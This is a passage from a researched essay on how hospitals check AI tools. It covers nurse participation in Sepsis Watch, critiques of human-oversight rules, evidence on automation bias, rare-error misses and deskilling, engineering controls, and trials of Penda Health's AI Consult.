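It is much less clear whether patients did better. The team planned to compare care before and after the launch, with completion of the recommended treatment steps as the main outcome and deaths as a secondary one. Its 2020 paper gives only figures from before the launch. Of 1,377 patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department during the six months studied, 51% received antibiotics and two key tests within three hours, and 8.9% died in hospital. A later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, credits Sepsis Watch with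 improving treatment, but the percentages it cites are these pre-launch figures, and it describes the system as still under evaluation.

### What nurses' organisations and researchers want

In November 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, published *AI Comes for Nursing*, which makes the case from the nurses' side. In it, Wells and Park (2026) argue that hospitals are bringing in AI quickly, haphazardly and almost covertly. They write that nurses have to work with untested tools, often without being told who is responsible when a tool makes an error. They reject technical benchmarks as a sufficient test because a tool can meet its benchmark and still change nurses' work, and who has power over them, for the worse. If that is right, a hospital cannot evaluate a tool properly without asking the people who use it. Wells and Park took this approach themselves,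 building their inventory of AI tools largely from what nurses told them.

Wells and Park's evidence is narrow. The Chinese financial news service Gelonghui (格隆汇, 2026) reports that they held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60 nurses, all of them members of the union National Nurses United. Wells and Park acknowledge that they cannot tell how common these experiences are or compare types of hospital. The hospital company HCA, whose scheduling software some of the nurses criticised, replied that the views of 16 union members could not show how well the software works. The AI Now Institute also has its own position. Its *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* says that the institute works with healthcare unions and wants to treat workers and patients as "co-producers of knowledge and policy expertise".

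The American Nurses Enterprise, which includes the American Nurses Association (ANA), is less hostile to the technology. Its chief nursing officer, Brad Goettl, told Hagland (2026), in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, that he was excited about AI that detects sepsis early. He was concerned that companies develop clinical tools without nurses' input and that nurses do not govern them. He wants hospitals to involve both nurses who specialize in clinical informatics, who know how an alert moves through the record system, and triage nurses, who know what happens when an alert arrives while they are assessing a patient.

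A report by the ANA goes further. As HIT Consultant (2026) summarises it, nurses should be "the final authority in all care decisions", and opaque systems are incompatible with professional accountability. Sepsis Watch would meet neither standard, because it gives no reasons for its scores and its rules forbid nurses to diagnose or treat sepsis independently. Nurses helped design it, so taking part in design does not guarantee that they get what the ANA asks for. Doctors would also have their own views about who should have final authority.

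*The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo) reports that National Nurses United, the union whose members spoke to AI Now, would prefer more nurses to more AI. Advisory Board (2024) reported that 60% of the nurses in the union's survey did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Among nurses whose workplaces used software to predict patients' outcomes and needs, 40% said they could not change its scores to reflect their own judgment. The union has an interest in such results, but a hospital could check whether its own nurses can change the scores.

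All these organisations represent nurses or work with their unions, and they would gain influence if hospitals did as they ask. Hospitals have an interest in showing that they already do what these organisations want. *The new voice in health system AI decisions* (Diaz, 2026), published in a trade magazine for hospital managers, reported that workers at Kaiser, HCA and Mayo Clinic were shaping AI investments and the design of tools. HCA may well consult some of its workers while others find out about a tool only when it changes their shifts.

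### Objections to participation

Some critics who favour worker power think participation often fails to provide it. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which a company points to its consultations to make a system look legitimate. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. In participation as work, people's labour improves a system, often without their knowing it or being credited. In consultation, designers ask for views and then decide for themselves. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which the people affected have real power. By these definitions, patchwork is participation as work, and Sepsis Watch was mostly consultation.

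Defenders can accept the warning and ask what workers can change or stop. Duke's record is mixed. Leaders held the committee seats, but nurses did get the procedure for phone calls changed. The team also wrote in its one-page fact sheet for clinicians that use of the model should stop if clinical staff raise concerns about how people are using it. As written, this is close to Toyota's cord, but the instruction doesn't guarantee that anyone will respond.

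Employers also worry that workers will use a say over AI to protect their jobs. This worry has some basis. The Real News Network's *New York City nurses say AI is replacing them* reports that nurses at Montefiore, a New York hospital system, blame AI for layoffs, while the hospital denies that it replaced workers with the software in question. A nurse who expects a tool to eliminate her colleagues' jobs has a reason to exaggerate its faults. But vendors and managers have reasons to play those faults down, and a specific report, such as one that a patient's weight on file is wrong, is easy to check whatever the motive behind it.

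Nurses also sometimes judge AI favourably. At Children's Health in Dallas, nurses compared summaries written by surgeons with AI versions of them. The nurses who led the project report in *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* (Hagland, 2026) that they evaluated 117 summaries and that the AI versions did better on seven of nine qualities. The AI versions were not always accurate or up to date, which matters a great deal because a nurse has little reason to doubt a clear and well-organised summary.

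Job losses count differently in the two arguments. A worker's fear for her job may bias her account of where a system fails, but if the aim is fairness, her job is one of the things at stake and she is entitled to defend it. Staffing also affects safety. Linda Flynn and colleagues found in 2012 that nurses in more supportive working environments did more to intercept medication errors.

Participation also takes time and money. Sepsis Watch took more than two years to launch, and Duke estimated that it required about 8,000 hours of staff time, roughly four years of work for one person, not counting the students and trainees who helped. Only part of that time was spent consulting people, since the team also had to build a new model and connect it to the hospital's records. Still, a hospital that buys software from a vendor who updates it every few months cannot repeat such a process for every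 version. Involving workers after launch takes less time and money. At Duke, a month of feedback from a small group of nurses prompted several changes. Leaving clinicians out also causes problems, as the hospital learned from the pop-ups that staff kept cancelling.

Finally, the workers who take part may not be typical. Two nurses helped to design Sepsis Watch, and people who volunteer for such projects may like technology more than their colleagues do. UTOPIA's partner was a union of graphic workers, although journalists would also have to work with new newspaper systems. This is a limited problem for the knowledge argument. If one nurse points out that patients' recorded weights go out of date, the hospital can search its records to see how often this happens. The problem matters more for fairness, because two nurses whom managers picked cannot consent on behalf of the rest. Elections would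 help with that, but they might not select the people who know most about the software.

### Evidence that participation reduces harm

There is very little evidence on whether participation raises the interception rate or reduces harm from AI. Studies usually test a tool as a whole. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, for example, compared care before and after two emergency departments adopted a different sepsis model. In-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, and patients received antibiotics sooner when nurses reported that they had alerted a doctor. This suggests that nurses' responses affect the result, but the study cannot show whether involving nurses in the design would have improved it.

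Reports of projects led by frontline staff tend to measure other outcomes, such as time saved. *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, by the consultancy McKinsey, says that Mercy Health cut the time nurses spent on end-of-shift notes by 83% with an AI tool that frontline nurses helped to introduce. Faster notes may leave more time for patients, or they may contain errors that nobody read closely enough to catch. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review of how hospitals start using prediction models, could not combine the results of the studies it covered because their designs and outcomes differed too much.

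Controlled experiments on worker participation in other kinds of work have had mixed results. In 1948 Lester Coch and John French reported on a Virginia pajama factory that was changing how its workers did their jobs. In the group where managers simply announced the change, output stayed low and 17% of the workers quit within 40 days. Output soon rose above its old level, and nobody quit, where all the workers helped plan the change. French and two colleagues tried a similar experiment in a Norwegian footwear factory and found no difference in output.

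Neither experiment measured safety. A Finnish trial by Eija Haukka and colleagues (2008) came closer by measuring muscle and joint pain among 504 workers in 119 municipal kitchens. In randomly chosen kitchens, workers identified the most physically demanding tasks and redesigned them. They made hundreds of changes but had no less pain than workers in the other kitchens. Kitchen workers know which tasks hurt, so the trial is a reason not to assume that people who know where a problem lies can fix it through redesign.

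A direct test for AI would compare two versions of the same tool, one specified with nurses' help and one without. Researchers would randomly assign the versions to hospital wards, plant the same errors in both, and count how many errors reached the bedside, how many of those the nurses caught there, and how many correct orders the nurses delayed.

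## The view that frontline checking gives false assurance

A human check gives false assurance when the people who rely on it believe it catches more errors than it does. Suppose a hospital will accept order-drafting software only if at most one order in 1,000 reaches a patient with a harmful error. The software makes a harmful error in 1% of its drafts, and managers assume that staff will catch 90% of these errors, which would just meet the limit. If staff catch only 30%, seven orders in 1,000 reach patients with a harmful error. The staff have still prevented some harm, but the managers would have rejected the software if they had known the true catch rate.

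Critics of frontline checking think that misjudgements like this are common, and that rules requiring human oversight encourage them.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, developed this argument for government decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms, such as software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Others require that officials stay free to disagree with the machine, or that human involvement be "meaningful", for example by giving officials training and explanations. All of them depend on officials being able to tell good output from bad.

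Green's first premise is that people cannot reliably check algorithms' outputs. They defer to algorithms that are wrong, and when they do override an algorithm, they often replace a better judgment with a worse one. Explanations do not reliably help, and can make people more willing to accept a wrong output.

He then argues that oversight rules legitimize flawed systems. When people complain that an agency's algorithm is inaccurate or biased, the agency can reply that a human has the final say. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose workings the defendant could not inspect. It did so partly because judges could disagree with the scores. The court also required written warnings about the tool's limits, but neither safeguard made the scores more accurate.

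His last premise is that the rules shift responsibility onto the worker. Agency leaders choose the system and a vendor builds it, but the frontline operator takes the blame for not correcting it. Other researchers call this position a moral crumple zone.

The premises need different kinds of evidence. Experiments can show that people miss errors, but they can't show that agencies adopt worse systems because a human will check them. If an agency would have bought the same software anyway, even a weak reviewer is a small gain. The complaint about blame does not depend on the worker's ability, since a company can unfairly blame even a very capable worker for a system she did not choose.

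Green's subject also makes checking unusually hard. A judge cannot tell by looking at a defendant that a prediction about the next two years is wrong, but the gentamicin nurse could find the error within a minute by weighing her patient.

Green proposes replacing these rules with "institutional oversight." Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify giving it a part in the decision and show empirical evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review these justifications democratically, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. An agency that had never tested its reviewers could not count them as a safeguard. The process would be slow, and an agency that wants a system has a reason to design an easy test. But the alternative is to trust a check that nobody has measured, and psychologists have known since the 1940s that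 people do some kinds of checking poorly.

### Attention that fades

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long its radar operators could search for submarines before they started to miss them. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a clock face with a pointer that moved one step every second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, it moved two steps, and the observer had to report it. The observers watched for two hours and missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last.

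Most of the decline came early, which fits Bainbridge's warning that attention fades after about half an hour. But Mackworth also found that observers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not get worse. The decline is therefore a serious problem for someone who supervises a self-driving car all afternoon, but less of one for a nurse, who moves between patients and has something to do for each of them.

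### Errors that hardly ever occur

In Mackworth's task, the signal disappeared if the observer did not catch it at once, whereas someone checking a scan or a draft order can look for as long as they like. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws this distinction and notes that a radiologist screening women for breast cancer in North America can expect only three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

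In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested whether rarity alone makes people miss things. Volunteers searched artificial images of X-rayed luggage for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when 1% of the bags did. Researchers have since found this prevalence effect in searches for driving hazards and in medical images, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

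Even trained experts miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped known cases, half of them with cancer, into the ordinary work of a breast screening clinic, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. They also had radiologists read the same cases as a single set, in which cancer was common. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% in the set.

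The rarity of each kind of target matters too. Stephen Mitroff analysed data from a game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who often sees one kind of AI error may therefore stay alert to it but miss an unusual one.

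Part of the effect is reasonable, since a checker should demand stronger evidence when errors are rarer. But people also stop searching sooner, so they may never look at the evidence.

Improving an AI system therefore makes its remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose Wolfe's volunteers check 1,000 outputs. If half are wrong, they miss 7% of 500 errors, or 35. If the developers cut the error rate to 1%, the volunteers miss 30% of 10 errors, or 3. Patients are much safer with the better system, but the number of missed errors fell only about twelvefold when errors became 50 times rarer. A manager who assumed that the volunteers would still miss 7% would expect fewer than one error to get through.

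### Too much trust in silence, too little in alarms

Automation bias makes a person miss a machine's error even when the evidence of it is visible. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed this in 1999 with students who flew a simple flight simulator. Half of the students had an automated aid that alerted them to events that needed a response. The researchers told these students that the aid was not perfect but the gauges in front of them were always right.

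On six occasions the aid gave no prompt for an event that the gauges showed. Students with the aid missed 41% of these events, while students without it missed 3%. On another six occasions the aid made a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, and students followed the recommendation 65% of the time.

Professional pilots made the same mistakes. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator with automation that sometimes failed. On average, the pilots missed about half of the failures that came without an alert. When a false engine fire message appeared, nearly all of them shut the engine down, even though the other instruments showed no fire. Many later remembered seeing a second sign of fire that had never appeared.

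If the automation warns people too often, they may instead ignore it when it is right, a problem known as alert fatigue. James Bliss and colleagues (1995) interrupted students with alarms during a demanding task. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true. Someone who responds to only a quarter of the alarms ignores about three quarters of the real emergencies, because true and false alarms sound alike.

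Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) looked for alert fatigue in the records of 112 primary care clinicians. For each additional reminder shown during a visit, clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But the researchers found no sign that clinicians tired of a newly introduced alert over time, so uninformative alerts seem to be more of a problem than general weariness. The staff at Duke who kept cancelling their old sepsis notifications may have learned that most were useless.

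If a hospital's medication software warns about too much, nurses dismiss the warnings. If the hospital then keeps only the few reliable warnings, nurses may start to treat the absence of a warning as proof that a dose is safe.

### Loss of skill

A worker who lets a machine do part of the job may become worse at that part. In a 2026 survey of American health workers, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI, according to Scientific American. Such worries are weak evidence of skill loss, but researchers have also measured how using AI during colonoscopies affects doctors.

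In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The study compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

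Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, in examinations without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

The study, in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead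 to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

The results with AI switched on give another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, also below the earlier 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, the AI would probably have made up for more of it. A heavier workload would lower detection rates both with and without AI.

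It would also be surprising if doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience forgot how to recognise an adenoma within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without the AI. That would be a drop in effort, which a hospital might reverse faster than a loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial tested whether any such change lasts. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, whether or not it was an adenoma.

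| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was gone. The inexperienced doctors improved while they had it, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they had kept almost none of the gain. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to roughly 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

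Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Perhaps people relax while they expect help and recover when it ends.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital for three years while half of its examination rooms had AI. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. But over three years, ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

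None of these studies measured whether doctors find the growths that the software misses, which is what matters most for catching AI failures. If the AI is always on and works well, patients may benefit even as doctors' unaided skill declines. In a trial of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, detection rose by 4 percentage points at the sites that adopted AI and fell slightly at the others, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The harm from lost skill would appear when the software fails, and an average detection rate can hide it.

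### Bad working conditions or human limits

Defenders of frontline workers can reply that many of these experiments test people in badly designed jobs. Someone who stares at a pointer for two hours, or has to judge a risk score with no other information and no time, will do poorly, but that is weak evidence about how a nurse will do when she can see the patient, weigh him and refuse to give the drug. Green also sees that conditions matter. He told the *Financial Times* that human overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025), and an employer could give them fewer cases.

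The reply holds up well for declining vigilance, which Mackworth prevented with rest breaks. It also holds for much alert fatigue, because a hospital can remove repeated and useless warnings. Regular practice without the AI might counter loss of skill, but the results of the colonoscopy studies conflict too much to show how much practice a doctor needs, or whether experienced doctors need any.

It works less well against automation bias. Skitka's students had independent information in front of them and knew it was more reliable than the aid. The pilots had years of training and full authority over the aircraft. Adding a second person did not help in a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, where two-person crews followed wrong advice and missed unannounced events as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but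 no better at noticing events the aid had missed. Still, the participants had to fly while they checked, so these experiments do not show what a person would do with more time.

The rarity of errors is the hardest problem to dismiss. In the search experiments, the target stayed in plain view, and the volunteers could take their time and report whatever they saw. The radiologists in the breast screening study were experts doing their normal work. Giving checkers more time, information and authority does not solve this problem, because errors remain just as rare, and good conditions elsewhere in a hospital make them rarer.

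*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists many remedies that psychologists have tried with little success. Forcing people to wait before they answered did not eliminate the effect. Using an eye tracker to show people the parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not make them search more thoroughly. Filming them improved detection overall but left the effect of rarity as large as before. Studies of having two people search have had mixed results. Some of the misses in these experiments come from people pressing the "nothing here" button too quickly, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes, and a chance to correct the answer can help with those. Pressing too quickly cannot fully explain the effect, since it also occurs in clinics.

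The effect did disappear when researchers changed the instructions, asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target instead of asking whether a target was present. But under these instructions people pick an item every time, even when no target is present. When other researchers added a second question about whether the chosen item was really a target, the effect returned. A hospital could still use the idea by asking a doctor which of thirty drafts looks most doubtful and then having someone weigh that patient. The effect might not return in this case, because the second step would be a measurement instead of another judgment, but the experiments did not test this.

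The more practical remedy is to plant some errors so that they are less rare. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the displays contained one. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, either scattered through the task or in a block in the middle, and false alarms stayed very low. An earlier experiment with blocks of planted targets also improved detection but increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

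Planting errors mainly helps people catch similar ones. When Becker and colleagues had people search for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the planted targets. Eye tracking showed that people looked more readily at shapes like those they had recently been shown, but did not inspect more of the display. A hospital that plants orders based on patients' old weights may train its staff to catch that error without making them better at noticing when the AI has confused two patients with the same surname.

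The defenders' best remaining point is that these experiments tested people who were searching for errors, and the gentamicin nurse was not. Rarity may matter less when a worker comes across an error while doing something else, although a nurse who has hung a thousand correct drips might also stop comparing the dose with the patient. If a hospital required her to weigh every patient before giving gentamicin, she would not need to suspect an error, but she would need to keep weighing patients even after months in which the scales had matched the record every time.

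The rarity of errors also complicates Green's proposal to test human oversight before use. If an agency tests its reviewers on outputs of which half are wrong, the result will overstate how well they catch errors at work. If they behaved like Wolfe's volunteers, they would catch 93% of the errors in the test but only 70% at work, where 1% of outputs are wrong. In a realistic test, errors would have to be as rare as they are at work. That would take a lot of work, since reviewers would have to check about 5,000 outputs to come across 50 errors.

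Airports avoid some of this problem by testing screeners on the job. Many countries require software that inserts images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards that they were fake. But these images also make weapons seem more common, so the measured catch rate is probably higher than it would be if the airport stopped using them.

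## The view that machines and better design should catch the errors

If people overlook errors because errors are rare, a hospital can try to rely less on people. Safety engineers have long preferred this approach. They rank protective measures in a hierarchy of controls. The version taught by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health has five levels. The best measure is to eliminate the hazard, and the next best is to replace it with something less dangerous. Engineering controls, such as guards on machines, come third. Administrative controls, such as training, rules and warning signs, come fourth, and protective equipment, such as gloves, comes last. Engineers prefer the measures near the top because these depend less on what people remember to do.

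A hospital could eliminate the stale-weight error by setting its software not to calculate a dose from any weight recorded before the current admission. It could substitute an antibiotic whose dose depends less on weight. A scale built into the bed, linked to software that blocks doses inconsistent with the measured weight, would be an engineering control. A policy that nurses must weigh patients is an administrative control, which is weaker, and relying on a nurse to notice that a patient is thin is weaker still.

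On this view, a ward where nurses catch many errors has a design problem. If nurses had stopped six doses based on patients' old weights last month, an engineer would ask why the software let those doses reach the bedside. The nurses would have to catch the next six as well, whereas a change to the software would protect every patient on every shift.

### How much better the system has to be

Better design can backfire if people catch a smaller share of errors once the system improves. Suppose a hospital's AI system gets 5% of its outputs wrong and staff catch 60% of the errors. The hospital then buys a better system, and staff trust it so much that they catch only 20% of its errors.

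| System | Outputs that are wrong | Errors caught | Outputs whose errors get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 5% | 60% | 2.0% |
| New, much more reliable | 1% | 20% | 0.8% |
| New, slightly more reliable | 3% | 20% | 2.4% |

The much more reliable system is safer even though staff have become worse at checking it. The slightly more reliable one makes fewer errors than the old system but lets more of them through. If *e* is the error rate and *c* is the share of errors that staff catch, the new system is safer when

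$$\frac{e_{\text{new}}}{e_{\text{old}}} < \frac{1 - c_{\text{old}}}{1 - c_{\text{new}}}$$

In this example the right-hand side is 0.4 / 0.8, so the error rate has to fall by more than half, to below 2.5%. A system with an error rate below 2% would be safer than the old one even if nobody checked its outputs. But if staff had been catching 95% of the old system's errors, an unchecked replacement would need an error rate below 0.25% to be safer. Replacing human checks is therefore riskiest where those checks work well.

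The rarity of errors alone probably won't cancel the benefit of a better system, since people like Wolfe's volunteers would still let fewer errors through in total. For that total to rise, the share of errors that workers catch would probably have to fall for other reasons too, such as a cut in nursing hours. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which they aren't.

### Computerized ordering and barcodes

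Hospitals began replacing handwritten prescriptions with computerized ordering long before they had AI to draft the orders. David Bates and colleagues tested one such system at a large hospital and reported the results in *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention* (1998). They counted the errors that nobody intercepted and that injured patients or could have. This is the right measure for the trade-off because it depends on both how many errors people made and how many they caught.

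In the six hospital units the researchers compared before and after the change, these errors fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.86 per 1,000 patient-days. But most of the drop was in errors that did no harm, which fell from 5.99 to 0.98. Errors that injured patients fell only from 4.69 to 3.88, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also did not randomize the comparison of computerized ordering with the old method, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed. They did randomize an additional measure, which changed pharmacists' role and how teams worked, and found no further benefit from it.

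Computerized ordering also created new risks of error. Ross Koppel and colleagues studied a widely used system at a teaching hospital between 2002 and 2004. They surveyed 261 junior doctors, interviewed staff, and followed doctors and nurses at work. *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (2005) describes 22 types of error that the system made more likely. For example, doctors mistook a display of the pharmacy's stock for dosing guidance. The system spread a patient's drugs over several screens, so doctors could not easily see them all at once. It also separated functions in a way that made it easier to order a double dose.

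Koppel and colleagues identified risks and asked how often doctors saw them, but did not measure whether the hospital had more errors than it would have had with paper. Carolyn Clancy, who led the US agency that helped fund the work, cautioned in *Patient Safety/Quality* that the study covered only one hospital and one product. Critics added that the product dated from the late 1960s and that the hospital no longer used it. Still, some of the problems also occurred with other systems. *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*, a later analysis of 2,522 medication errors, again found wrong doses and duplicate orders, along with orders that never arrived where they should have. *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* calls the overall reduction in errors from computerized ordering "uncontroversial", but also cites hospitals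 where the more severe errors increased.

Barcodes are meant to catch medication errors at the bedside. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and the software warns her if they don't match the order. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) draws on observations of nurses using these systems, interviews with staff and logs of overrides. It reports 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*. Nurses sometimes gave a drug without scanning it, or without scanning the patient.

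They often had good reasons. Some drugs had no barcode and others had several, and scanning a wristband could mean waking a patient. Koppel and colleagues proposed making the procedure easier to follow than to avoid. This is good engineering advice, but it also shows that an engineering control can depend on the cooperation of the people it was supposed to make less important. Staff could also work around the rule against old weights. If the software requires a new weight and the ward's only scale is broken, a busy nurse may type in the old weight with today's date.

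Even perfect scanning would not have caught the gentamicin error. The order was for 460 mg of gentamicin for that patient, so the drug, the patient and the order would all have matched.

### AI that checks clinicians

AI can check many decisions that are hard to cover with fixed rules. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to look for mistakes by its clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients but are not doctors. As an officer types, the tool sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The officer sees a green tick if the model finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red pop-up for a serious one. The officer must acknowledge a red pop-up but can ignore its advice.

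Penda randomly assigned the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without it. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a random sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. That is about seven fewer treatment errors per 100 visits, though by these figures roughly half of the visits with AI still had a treatment error.

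OpenAI made the model, paid for this study, took part in the analysis and chose the physicians who rated the notes. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, and most of the others worked at Penda.

It is not clear that patients were better off. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group. This difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

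The tool also worked only when clinicians acted on it. In the first weeks, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, both among clinicians who had the tool and among those for whom the software recorded alerts without showing them. Penda then made the tool more reliable, coached its staff and told each clinician how they compared with colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. During the early period, an infant with low blood oxygen died after the tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts.

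On the other hand, clinicians seemed to learn from the tool. The share of visits in which their first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the group without AI. This is some evidence that automated checking doesn't make people less skilled, at least over a few months.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at Penda that mainly measured patient outcomes. The trial had funding from the Gates Foundation, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The researchers randomized 103 clinical officers and followed 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians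 and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Independent physicians judged the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans to be better.

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They considered 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought 716 of these responses were not clinically justified.

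An engineer might propose that the software block clinicians until they comply, but they would then also have had to follow the 42 bad alerts. Forcing compliance would be safer only if following the bad alerts did less harm than clinicians cause by disregarding the good ones. The software could instead block only the kinds of order for which its alerts are almost never wrong.

Clinicians do not seem good at telling the AI's good advice from its bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 visits in which Penda's staff had used an earlier version of the tool. The tool gave harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%). Clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. The gap may be partly an artefact, because in many of the most serious cases the AI had endorsed a mistake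 already in the notes, and a clinician could "follow" that advice by changing nothing.

### Better notes or better care

Most of the good results from Penda come from physicians reading notes, and a tool that improves notes may not improve care to the same extent. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, received comments from an AI model and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient and later rated both versions without being told which was which.

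The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said after 95% of visits that the AI had helped them provide better care, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the AI's advice reduced this by less than one percentage point, a difference that could be due to chance. With the AI's advice, the health workers left out slightly fewer needed medications but ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless. They followed about a third of the AI's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

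Academic physicians also rated the plans for 59 of the patients, using only written records. They judged that the AI had cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had met the same 59 patients saw a drop of less than 4 points, which again could be due to chance. The academics had more training and may have been better at judging long-term risks, particularly from high blood pressure. But the physicians on site may have known things about the patients that weren't in the notes. If so, studies that rely on notes will overstate how well AI checkers work.

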